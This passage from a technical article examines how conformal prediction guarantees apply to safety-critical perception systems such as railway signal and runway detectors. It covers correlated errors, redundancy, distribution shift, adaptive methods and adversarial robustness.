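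A rate per signal is closer to what a safety analysis needs. The railway videos contain about 57 labelled signals per hour. If every missed signal were dangerous, a limit of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours would allow one miss in about 5.7 billion signals. Many signals show green, and missing one of those may only cause a delay, so the requirement would be somewhat looser. Checking it would still take far more signals than people could label.

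Counting every video frame as a separate example overstates the evidence, because successive frames of one signal tend to share the same errors. At 10 frames a second, a camera records a billion frames in a little over three years, but in that time the train passes only about 1.6 million signals. The effective number of examples is therefore much closer to 1.6 million than to a billion.

### Twelve images of one sign

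Using several images over time seems to be an easy way to turn a modest error rate into a very low one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a NASA example in which a system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect "No Entry" signs and warns the crew if they approach a restricted area. The pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs, so a failure of the warning counts as minor, and the target for the whole function is at most one failure per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this target between the parts of the system and allows for flight length and the number of signs. The learned component may then miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

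The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image has a miss probability p and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(fail) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12.

At p = 0.1, this is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the target limit. It reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124. So a detector that misses the sign in one image in ten, an error rate like those in the conformal studies, appears good enough.

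However, the images are not independent. The aircraft taxis at up to 15 metres a second and has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. After allowing for the pilot's reaction time and the braking distance, a little over a second is left for all 12 images. A faded or backlit sign will look much the same in each of them. In the worst case, the detector finds the sign in all 12 images or in none, and the failure rate is 10%, 500 times the target.

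A few difficult signs are enough to make the calculation wrong. Suppose that for 1 sign in 100, the detector misses the sign in 90% of its images, and that for the rest it misses the sign in about 9.2% of images. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the system fails on about 1% of signs, 50 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated. The paper uses the formula only to set requirements and states that developers must verify the system on realistic, correlated data. It also argues that the requirements are safe because random errors lie between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst, one that is consistently wrong. That argument is weak because a detector anywhere between random and consistently wrong can meet the 10% requirement and still miss the target for signs. The protection comes from the separate requirement on whole taxi operations,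 which takes a lot of data to verify. Showing a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign, with no failures.

Pai's own sample size, 26,393 independent images, serves a different purpose, which is to keep the measured miss rate within 1.2 percentage points of the true one with 99.9% probability. Pai describes the bound behind this number as pessimistic, and a sharper one would need fewer images. These figures all concern a minor failure, whose permitted rate is a million times that of a failure that could destroy a large aircraft.

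A conformal procedure can use several images if the engineer treats each approach to a signal as one example and calibrates the combined result. The guarantee then holds however strongly the images are correlated, as long as the approaches are exchangeable. But n becomes the number of approaches, so extra images can improve the system without reducing the number of approaches needed to demonstrate a given error rate.

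### Two channels instead of one

Safety engineers often duplicate a component so that both copies have to fail before anything goes wrong. The signal reader that Picard and colleagues describe has two redundant channels for this reason. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If the failures have a correlation ρ, the probability that both channels fail is

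p² + ρp(1 − p).

For p = 0.001, the second term soon dominates.

| Correlation between failures | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to detect in most tests, yet it makes joint failures 11 times as common. Two networks' failures can easily be more correlated than that, because the networks are often trained on the same images and operate in the same fog.

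Zouzou and colleagues compared how accurately their two runway detectors placed boxes on the same images and saw no clear correlation. This is encouraging for combining them, but the comparison mostly covers ordinary images, on which both did well. The benefit of redundancy depends on the rare images where one detector fails badly, and a plot of all the images can't show whether the other tends to fail on those too.

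If two channels each have a guaranteed error level of 1%, the guaranteed level for both being wrong at once is still 1%, unless the engineer assumes something about how their errors are correlated. Calibrating the pair as one system can give a lower figure, but a claim of one in a million then needs at least 999,999 examples, as it would for a single network. Different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a radar, give a better reason to expect independent failures. That reason comes from physics and engineering, and the calibration data cannot confirm independence at such low error rates.

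### How fast the margins grow

Even with unlimited data, the bounding boxes might become too large to use. *Statistical Guarantees for Safe 2D Object Detection Post-processing* (Seferis, Burton and colleagues, 2023) investigates what happens as the acceptable error rate is lowered to reach high safety levels. Its conformal method covers the position and class of each object, missed objects, and detection in video.

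How much the boxes grow depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how common very large errors are. In the BDD100K tests by Cyusa Mukama and colleagues, described earlier, the typical worst-side margin was 15.7 pixels at an error level of 10% and 57.3 pixels at 1%. Two simple tail models fit both figures. Each tenfold reduction in the error level adds 41.6 pixels to the margin if the tail is exponential, and multiplies the margin by 3.65 if it follows a power law.

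| Error level | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 57 pixels | 57 pixels |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 pixels | 209 pixels |
| 1 in 10,000 | 141 pixels | 763 pixels |
| 1 in 1 million | 224 pixels | about 10,000 pixels |

BDD100K images are 720 pixels high, so under the power law the margin at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is taller than the image. The published margins at 20% and 5% suggest that the real tail lies between the power law and the exponential model. The exponential margins might be usable for a large object nearby, but not for a distant pedestrian.

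Statisticians use tail models to estimate events rarer than any in their data, such as the flood that a dam should withstand. They fit a curve to the largest observed values and extend it. An engineer could do the same with calibration errors and get a finite margin at one in a million from a few thousand images, but would lose the distribution-free guarantee. The two columns of the table agree at 1 in 100 but differ by a factor of more than 40 at one in a million, and a few thousand images are too few to determine which is closer to the truth. A tail model also assumes that the largest errors have the same causes as the moderately large ones, but a dirty lens or an unfamiliar type of signal might produce a different kind of error. Tail models also do not help with missed objects, which have no error in pixels to extrapolate.

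### Simulated examples

Simulation removes the cost of labelling, as it did for the braking-distance networks at Airbus. If the 181,000 calibration points used there were independent, taking the largest error among them as the error bound would support a failure rate of about 1 in 60,000 with 95% confidence.

Images are harder to simulate, because nobody has a validated model of everything a camera might see. A program that renders 100 railway scenes a second would produce a billion in about four months, each with a perfect label, but the guarantee would apply only to rendered scenes. If 1 real image in 10,000 contains something that the program never draws, the real failure rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000 even if the simulated rate is one in a billion. To support the lower figure, the engineer would have to show that such omissions are rarer than one in a billion, which is no easier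 than the original problem. Simulation is more useful for adding known rare conditions, such as snow at night, than for estimating how often unknown ones occur.

### Asking less of the network

The remaining option is to design the system so that its safety does not depend on a very low error rate in the learned part. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* (2024), by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French railway safety authority, EPSF, distinguishes between machine learning that acts directly, as in a driverless train that reads signals, and machine learning that informs a human operator. With a driver in charge, the network's target error rate can be higher, as in Pai's example. But driver and camera failures are correlated, because fog hides a signal from both and a driver who has come to rely on the system may look less carefully.

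A second design puts a conventional program between the network and the train. *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), from the French safety-software company CLEARSY, describes a network that proposes an answer, for example that the track ahead is clear, and an independent controller that checks it against rules on the gauge, curvature and parallelism of the rails. Safety depends only on the controller, so nobody has to justify the network's internal workings. In *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, a presentation from the International Union of Railways, Henon (2025) describes the same approach and notes that it works best where an answer is easy to verify.

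Rails suit this approach because they are parallel and a known distance apart. No such rule applies to a signal's colour, and a controller cannot check a signal that the network missed. It could, however, use a map of signal positions and brake if the network detects nothing where the map shows a signal. It could also treat a signal as red whenever the prediction set includes red, which is a conformal version of letting the classifier abstain. It would still be unable to detect the dangerous case, in which the prediction set for a red signal leaves out red.

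The controller has to reduce the risk far more than the network does. Suppose a train passes 57 signals an hour, the network is wrong about 1% of them, and every error that gets past the controller is dangerous. The network's 1% error rate reduces the risk by a factor of 100. To keep dangerous failures below one per 100 million hours, the controller may let through only about 1 in 57 million of the network's errors. Statistical testing could not prove such a figure for the controller either, so the case for it would rest on methods engineers already use for critical software, such as a strict development process and formal proof.

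The network's error rate still matters for keeping trains on time. If the controller stops the train after each error it catches, a 1% error rate means an unnecessary stop about every 1 hour and 45 minutes, which no operator would accept. At 1 in 1,000, the train would stop unnecessarily about every 17 hours. An average guarantee suits this purpose well because punctuality is also an average. A railway could support an error level of 1 in 1,000 with about a thousand independent examples.

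## What happens when operating data differ from calibration data?

Every guarantee described so far assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable. In industry, this assumption rarely holds exactly. A small difference between operating and calibration data lowers coverage only a little, and several methods can restore part of a larger loss. But each method needs extra information, such as how conditions have changed or the true answers for examples seen during operation.

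### How exchangeability fails

- Successive video frames resemble each other, and each new journey brings its own combination of weather, camera and line.
- Time series drift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, study electricity transfers between two Australian states, which were noisier in the middle of a two-and-a-half-year period than at either end. Margins based on the calmer early data were too small for the middle.
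- Simulated images differ from real ones. *LARD* (2023), the dataset behind the runway study, consists mostly of synthetic images because they are easier to collect. A landing aircraft sees only real runways.
- Companies move a system to new places or use it in new seasons. In a test on American election results, Barber and colleagues built intervals from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and applied them to the other 1,957. Coverage was 74% instead of 90%.
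- Engineers reuse the calibration data, for example to choose between two networks, as may have happened with the COCO images in the SeqCRC tests.
- Acting on the predictions changes the data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when interacting agents update their safety margins, they also behave differently, which can change the errors that the margins have to cover. A train that slowed down whenever a box was large would similarly collect different images.

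### How the railway and runway studies divided their images

Andéol and colleagues report how many railway images they used for calibration and testing, but do not mention keeping all images from a given line in the same set. The dataset has about 83 images per line. A random division into 1,914 calibration and 1,500 test images would put about 47 images from each line in the calibration set and 37 in the test set. The measured coverage would then apply to further images from the same 41 journeys, but would be weak evidence of coverage on a line that the team had never filmed.

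The team trained some of the networks further on railway images. If those images came from the same journeys too, these networks' errors may be smaller on the calibration images than they would be on a new line. The test would not reveal this, because the errors would be smaller on the test images too.

Dividing the data by line would give a more relevant result. Suppose the team set aside 20 lines and calculated the margin needed to cover 90% of the detected signals on each one. At α = 0.1, the conformal margin is the 19th smallest of these 20. If the lines are exchangeable with a new one, that margin has at least a 90% probability of covering at least 90% of the detected signals on the new line. However, n falls from 1,914 to 20, so α cannot be lower than 1 in 21. A few of the filmed lines share track around the large Paris stations, so the team would have to keep those lines together.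 Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that long-term use will require different assumptions, suited to continuous streams of data.

In the runway study, Zouzou and colleagues drew their calibration and test images from the same mixture of real and synthetic images. The two groups can therefore be exchangeable, but neither matches what a camera sees in flight. If coverage were 80% on synthetic images and 60% on real ones, it would be 76% on a set with four synthetic images for every real one, close to the published figures, but only 60% in flight. The study reports only pooled coverage, so readers cannot check for such a gap from the published results. YOLOv5's average precision was 99.5% on synthetic validation images and 96.9% on the mixed test set, which suggests that the real images may be harder.

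*LARD 2.0* (2026) is better suited to such a check. It combines images from five sources and labels them by operational design domain, the range of conditions a system is designed for. Here the domain is a cone of positions along the landing approach, with an extra band around it. A team could use these labels to report coverage separately for each source and to see how quickly it falls just outside the intended approach.

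### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the operating distribution lies at a distance d from the calibration distribution, then

coverage in operation ≥ 1 − α − d.

Once the engineer has fixed the margin, "the enlarged box contains the signal" is an event, so its probability differs by at most d between the two distributions. Averaging over calibration sets does not increase this difference. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this result for software that decides when to stop searching for a better solution. It also proves a version that holds with a stated confidence for a single calibration set.

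In the earlier day-and-night example, the boxes contain 92% of signals by day and 52% at night, and 5% of the signals appear at night. The table shows what happens if only the share of night signals changes.

| Signals seen at night | Coverage | Total variation distance | Lowest coverage the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| 20% | 84% | 0.15 | 75% |
| 50% | 72% | 0.45 | 45% |
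| 100% | 52% | 0.95 | 0% |

If half the signals are seen at night, coverage is 0.5 × 92% (day) + 0.5 × 52% (night) = 72%. The box then fails on 280 signals in 1,000 instead of 100, although the network and the margin haven't changed. A railway could cause this shift just by running more trains on winter evenings.

The bound is much lower than the real coverage because it has to hold in the worst case, where the system always succeeds in the conditions that have become rarer and always fails in those that have become more common. Here the two success rates differ by only 40 percentage points, so coverage falls by 0.45 × 40, or 18 points. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar gap for a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems, whose coverage stayed well above the bound even on graduate-level science questions.

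Barber and colleagues show that the bound can use the distance between the distributions of errors, which is never larger than the distance between the distributions of the data and can be far smaller. Suppose a railway fits a new camera with slightly different colours. Every image might be recognizable as new, so the distance between the distributions of images would be 1. But if the network's errors keep the same distribution, coverage does not change. A shift can also raise coverage, for example if the electricity transfers become less noisy. Without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will raise or lower coverage.

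For critical systems, the main difficulty is that the distance d is added to the error level α. With α = 0.1, a distance of 0.01 allows an error rate of 11% instead of 10%. With α = 0.001, the same distance allows 1.1%, which is 11 times the target. Barber and colleagues give another bound that multiplies the error level instead, but it requires stronger assumptions about how the data depart from exchangeability.

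### Weighting by likelihood ratios

If only the mix of day and night changes, separate margins for the two groups already solve the problem, because a system with 90% coverage in each group has 90% coverage for any mix of them.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, offer a method for changes that don't fall into a few groups. Covariate shift means that some kinds of input become more or less common, while the relation between an input and its true answer stays the same. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

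w(x) = (probability of x in operation) / (probability of x in the calibration data).

When the share of night signals rises from 5% to 50%, a night image gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and a daytime image gets 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The margin q̂ is then the smallest score for which

total weight of calibration examples with Sᵢ ≤ q̂ ≥ (1 − α) × [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)],

where w(x) is the weight of the new input. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule. With 1,000 calibration images, the 50 taken at night now count for as much as the 950 taken by day. The guarantee is at least 90% coverage over the new mix, though coverage at night can still be lower than by day.

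Relying heavily on a few examples makes the margin less stable. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², is 190 here, so the finished system's coverage varies about as much as it would with only 190 calibration images.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aerofoils (wing sections), using 5,000 random divisions of the data. At a 90% target, unweighted split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted test examples. When they resampled the test data to favour certain values of two of the five inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting with the exact ratio brought it back to 90.8%. Coverage then varied more between repetitions than without the shift, by almost exactly the amount expected from the effective sample size.

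In practice, engineers don't know the ratio and have to estimate it. They can train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from operating inputs, which doesn't require the true answers for the operating inputs. If the classifier gives a probability p that an input comes from operation, the weight is p/(1 − p). In the aerofoil test, weights from two kinds of classifier both gave 91.0% coverage. One of the classifiers, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the shifted data, which made the weight infinite. The team had to restrict its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, and some of the resulting intervals were still much longer than those from the simpler classifier.

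This problem would be far worse with images. A good classifier could probably distinguish rendered runways from photographed ones every time. Almost all the weight would then go to the new image, so the margin would be infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if the shift comes from a change in one simple variable, the engineer needs the ratio only for that variable. For example, a railway can work out the share of night running from its timetable. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) still lists an estimate of the ratio as a requirement for weighted intervals.

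Weighting also cannot make up for conditions missing from the calibration data. If no calibration image shows snow, there are no snow images to weight more heavily. And weighting doesn't correct for a change in what counts as the correct answer. If annotators began to include the signal's post in the box, the same image would have a different correct box, and the old errors would be a poor guide however the engineer weighted them.

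#### Letting the classifier label the new data

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate on unlabelled operating images, using the classifier's own answers (pseudo-labels) in place of the true ones. A classifier that is confidently wrong will look correct by its own labels, so they raise the threshold and replace some pseudo-labels with random ones when the classifier is unsure. On three standard image collections, this reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. The guaranteed coverage depends on how accurate the classifier was on the original data and how far the images of each class have shifted, and measuring that shift would require labels.

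### Giving recent data more weight

Barber and colleagues choose weights before they see the data, according to how much they trust each example to resemble the new one. For data that change over time, the weight can shrink by a constant factor ρ at each step into the past. With ρ = 0.99, an example from 100 steps ago counts for about 37% as much as the new example, which has a weight of 1. This method has a guarantee for any data at all:

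coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

Here dᵢ measures how much swapping example i with the new example changes the distribution of the whole sequence, in total variation distance. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two examples. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0 and the full guarantee of 1 − α applies. An engineer who guards against drift therefore loses no coverage if the drift never happens. Estimated likelihood ratios do not offer this protection.

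Suppose the data are independent and their distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per step. With 1,000 equally weighted examples, the bound on lost coverage is 10 percentage points. If the weights instead shrink by a factor of ρ = 0.99 with each step back in time, the bound is 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or 2 points. This weighting helps less after a sudden change. If the change happened k steps ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. This bound is 100 points immediately after the change, when no coverage is guaranteed, and falls to 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

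Fading weights also limit how low the error level α can be. The new example holds more than 1 − ρ of the total weight, and the margin is infinite unless α is at least that share. With ρ = 0.99, the margin is therefore infinite at error levels of 1% or lower, however much past data there is. An error level of 1 in 1,000 requires ρ above 0.999. Old examples then keep their influence so long that, with the same drift and a long history, the formula for lost coverage gives more than 20 percentage points. Fixed weights therefore suit forecasts with a 10% error level much better than functions that must almost never fail.

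*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the same weights to losses such as the share of missed signals, so a railway could also apply them to the image-level methods.

### Electricity and gas

Barber and colleagues tested fixed weights on 3,444 morning records from the Australian electricity data, with a 90% target and ρ = 0.99. They also ran every method on the same records in random order.

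| Method | Coverage, original order | Average width | Coverage, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% |
| Fixed weights | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% |
| Fixed weights, with a model that also favours recent data | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% |

Shuffling the data restored the ordinary method's coverage, so the shortfall must have come from changes over time and not from a poor model. The last row has the narrowest intervals because a model that follows the drift makes smaller errors. Changing only the margins brought coverage close to the target but widened the intervals.

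Mendil and colleagues demonstrated PUNCC on data from the same source, in a test that imitated continuous operation. After each new observation, they updated the training and calibration data and then made the next prediction. The target was again 90%. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 84% of the values, fixed weights with ρ = 0.99 covered 89%, and EnbPI, the ensemble method for time series described earlier, covered 90%.

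They describe 84% as approximately valid, which is generous. With about 600 independent test points, chance would typically move the result by 1.2 percentage points, so a shortfall of 6 points from the 90% target is large, although dependence between observations makes the comparison less exact. Over one stretch of 100 observations, the ordinary method's coverage fell well below its average, to around 60%, or about 40 misses instead of 10, even though the method was recalibrating on recent data at every step.

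The two adapted methods also lost coverage during that period, but less. The weighted method widened its intervals when errors grew. EnbPI kept its intervals at a steady width and relied on averaging 20 models, which made its predictions more stable. Its success is therefore partly due to a better forecasting model, and the test does not separate the effect of that model from the effect of the conformal step.

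Mendil and colleagues had faced the same difficulty in the Air Liquide study of gas demand. When they presented PUNCC a year later, they cited that study as evidence that how well such methods perform on time series depends on the problem and the data. A company cannot assume that the method that worked best on Australian electricity data will work best for its own customers, but it can test the methods by replaying its past data in order and counting the misses, as both electricity tests did.

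### Adjusting the error level during operation

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, leave the calibration scores unweighted and change the error level instead. After each prediction, they check whether the set contained the true answer and update the level for the next one:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a success, and γ is a step size the user chooses. A lower αₜ gives a larger set. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

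In the long run, this rule reaches the target for any sequence of data, however the distribution changes. If αₜ falls below 0, the next set contains every possible answer, so it cannot miss and the level goes back up. If αₜ rises above 1, the next set is empty, which is certain to be a miss, and the level comes down. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since it moves only in response to hits and misses, their running total must stay close to the target too. After T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

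(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

If the level starts at 0.1 and the step size γ is 0.005, this bound is 181/T after T predictions, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 and 1.8 points after 10,000. With a larger step size, the method adapts faster to a shift, but the set sizes fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. They show results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adjustment, coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range expected from chance alone. However, coverage could be poor for a month without noticeably changing a two-year average.

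The guarantee for online adjustment is weaker than the ordinary one because it covers only the average over the whole stream. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that online adjustment addresses shifts that are unknown and possibly large and sudden, where methods that tolerate limited departures from exchangeability no longer help. Perdomo and Recht's algorithm, which ignores the data, would meet the same kind of target, so users need to check the size of the prediction sets here too.

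Low error levels are again a problem. With a target error rate of α = 0.001 and a step size of γ = 0.005, a single miss lowers the working level from 0.001 to about −0.004, and each success raises it by only 0.000005. The next 800 or so sets would therefore contain every possible answer. A step size of 0.0005 would avoid this, but the bound would then guarantee an error rate of at most 2 in 1,000 only after two million predictions. The method also adjusts only after a failure has happened, which may be acceptable for a gas supplier but much less so for a train.

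Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, working at the electricity company EDF and several French research institutes, developed the method further in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022). They studied how the step size affects the width of the intervals and argued that the method also works well for time series in which each value depends on earlier ones. Their version, AgACI, removes the need to choose a step size by running the update with several at once and combining the resulting intervals, giving more weight to those that have recently done well. They applied it to day-ahead electricity prices. A follow-up study, *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024), found that the best results came from combining a conformal step with this kind of online aggregation.

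Electricity prices suit the method because the market publishes the true value soon after each forecast. The method is harder to apply to signal detection on trains, where nobody draws the correct box around each signal after the train passes it.

### Preparing for the worst case

If no true answers will arrive during operation, an engineer can make the sets large enough in advance to cover a range of possible shifts. By the total variation bound, if the operating distribution is within d of the calibration distribution, running the ordinary method at an error level of α − d guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α. For the 19 distance errors used earlier, with α = 0.1, allowing for d = 0.05 raises the margin from 4.6 m to 7.9 m. If d is as large as α, the margin must be infinite, which rules out the method for the move from 5% to 50% night, where d is 0.45.

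*Robust Validation* (2020) uses other measures of distance between distributions and shows how to estimate from the calibration data how large a shift to prepare for. The user specifies directions in which the inputs might shift, such as towards darker images. For each direction, the procedure finds the group of inputs with the lowest coverage among those that contain at least a chosen share of the data. It then sets the threshold so that, for most directions, coverage in this group reaches 1 − α. The resulting prediction sets protect against an increase in kinds of input that the calibration data already contain, but not against new kinds.

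An engineer can apply the same idea by hand to day and night. If the night margin is larger, using it at all times gives at least 90% coverage for every mix of day and night, but makes daytime boxes larger than necessary. Unlike likelihood-ratio weighting, this does not require predicting how many trains will run after dark.

Worst-case reasoning can also handle agents whose behaviour depends on their margins. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* accounts for the change in errors that updating the margins might cause. The approach comes from methods that protect against limited changes to the input, described in the next section.

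### Noticing a shift during operation

A company can also watch for a shift and stop relying on the guarantee when it finds one. Barber and colleagues mention sequential tests of exchangeability, which can serve as the basis for detecting when a change occurs. In one common form, an imaginary gambler bets on how each new error will rank among all the earlier ones, and the bet is settled when the true answer arrives. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The probability that a gambler who starts with €1 ever reaches €100 is then at most 1%. Reaching €100 is therefore strong evidence against exchangeability.

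For example, a gambler could bet that errors in the largest tenth will become more common. A fair bet might multiply the stake by 2.8 when such an error occurs and by 0.8 otherwise, since 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If the share of night signals jumps to 50%, errors exceed the old 90% margin 28% of the time instead of 10%. With a large stock of earlier errors, the gambler would typically reach €100 after about 36 signals. At the rate in the railway videos, that is less than an hour of running.

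Detection takes much longer when failures are rare. Suppose a margin should fail once in 1,000 signals and a shift triples that rate. Even the best bet on the number of failures would then typically take about 3,500 signals to reach €100. A test that uses the full range of errors could be faster, but only if the shift also affects the ordinary errors.

All these tests need true answers, or labels, to compare with the predictions. An electricity company gets them within hours or days. A railway would have to pay people to label a sample of images from its trains, and the results might arrive weeks after the data began to shift. Labelling only the images that look unusual would be cheaper, but those images would not be exchangeable with the calibration set even if conditions had stayed the same. In some cases, other equipment could supply approximate labels. If an aircraft records its position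 accurately, engineers could calculate afterwards where the runway should have appeared in each image. A railway could do something similar with a precise map of its signals.

Without labels, engineers can still compare the inputs with the calibration data, for example by the share of night images, the weather or the typical brightness. They can also train a classifier to distinguish recent images from calibration images, as in the weighting method, and raise an alarm if it does better than guessing. But the classifier may react to a harmless change, such as the new camera's colours, and it cannot detect a change in the correct answers when the images look the same. Barber and colleagues list as an open question whether any method can determine if coverage is likely to hold for a particular dataset.

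## Does the guarantee survive small or hostile changes to the input?

Changes to the input that are far too small to see can break coverage. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) calibrated ordinary image classifiers to 90% coverage, then altered each test image slightly in a way chosen to do as much damage as possible. Coverage fell to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 38% on ImageNet.

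The usual measure of such a change is the ℓ2 distance, here called pixel distance. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in the image, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. On the CIFAR images, the team allowed a distance of at most 0.125. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, moves each value by about half of one of the 255 steps in a standard image file. Random noise that faint would rarely matter, but moving every value in whichever direction lowers the true label's score does damage because thousands of tiny effects add up. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an ordinary network's top label led the next one by 10.2 points, and the whole lead disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. Researchers call such a change an attack, whether or not anyone intends it.

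### Coverage for every small change

Let X be a new image and X̃ an altered version at a distance of at most ε. A procedure has robust coverage if

P(the set built from X̃ contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

for every way of altering images by at most ε. The alteration can be different for each image and can exploit full knowledge of the network. The probability is still an average over images and calibration sets.

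The system receives only X̃, but the original image lies within ε of it. For each candidate answer y, the engineer therefore computes s̲(X̃, y), a lower bound on the scores that y receives across all images within ε of X̃. The prediction set contains every y for which s̲(X̃, y) ≤ q̂, where q̂ is the ordinary conformal threshold.

The original image is within ε of the altered one, so the lower bound for the true answer is no higher than its original score. If the ordinary set for the original image would have contained the true answer, the enlarged set for the altered image contains it too. Because the original image is exchangeable with the calibration images, the ordinary set would contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, and therefore so does the enlarged set.

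Any valid lower bound works, but a loose one lets more wrong answers into the prediction set. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) shows that the extra computation can also be done during calibration, so that the system needs none in operation. The engineer replaces each calibration score with an upper bound on the highest score within ε and computes the threshold from these bounds.

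### Smoothing and verification

Gendler and colleagues obtain their bound by random smoothing. They add random noise to an image many times and average the scores of the noisy copies. Two nearby images have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their average scores cannot differ much, whatever network is used. When converted with the inverse normal distribution function, the averaged score changes by at most ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 2ε, which worked well in their tests, the threshold rises by 0.5 on this converted scale, so a threshold of 0.80 on the averaged score would become 0.91.

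This works with any classifier, and coverage was slightly above 90% against the attacks the team tried. Smoothed scores with the ordinary threshold already gave 87–88%, so most of the recovery in coverage came from the smoothing and from training the networks on noisy images.

However, nobody can compute the average exactly. Gendler and colleagues estimated it from 256 noisy copies of each CIFAR image and left the sampling error to future work, so their proof covers the exact average but not the estimate. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) adds allowances for this error. With 256 copies and an error probability of 1 in 1,000, one of these allowances alone is 0.12, on a score that runs from 0 to 1. Jeary and colleagues report that the corrected method often returns every possible label unless further steps shrink the sets.

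Later work reduces the computation smoothing needs or tightens its bounds. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) gets a tighter bound by using more information about the scores, and *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reduces the number of bounds to one. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy per image, but it guarantees coverage of altered images only on average, so an image's true label may be in the set before the change and not after it.

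Jeary and colleagues instead use formal verification to calculate how far each output of the network can move when the image changes by up to ε. This needs no random sampling, and it also works with other measures of distance and for regression. But exact verification of standard networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note, so no known method is fast in every case. Faster verifiers give looser bounds, which tend to loosen further as networks get deeper.

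### Limiting how fast the output can change

Massena and colleagues, working within DEEL, build the limit into the network itself. A function f has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

Most networks have such a constant, but it is hard to find one small enough to be useful. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the whole network. If each of 20 layers can double a change, the product is about a million. The bound then allows an image change of 0.03 to move the output by more than 30,000, although the real effect may be far smaller.

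The DEEL networks keep the constant of every layer at 1 throughout training, so the product is also 1. They do this largely with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate a signal without stretching or shrinking it. This keeps the bound close to the network's actual behavior. After training, the weights can usually be exported to an ordinary network, which needs no extra computation to run. In the team's tests, the constraint added about 10–20% to training time.

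A small constant L is not enough by itself. Dividing every output of a network by 1,000 divides both L and the gap between the outputs for right and wrong labels by 1,000. The team therefore trained its networks with a loss function that widens this gap.

#### From the constant to the threshold

The nonconformity score is a version of LAC:

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f(x)_y − b)/T).

Here f(x)_y is the network's output for label y, and the engineer chooses the constants b and T. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its steepest slope is 1/4, so the score changes by at most 1/(4T) for each unit of change in the output. The output in turn changes by at most L for each unit of pixel distance. Multiplying the two gives

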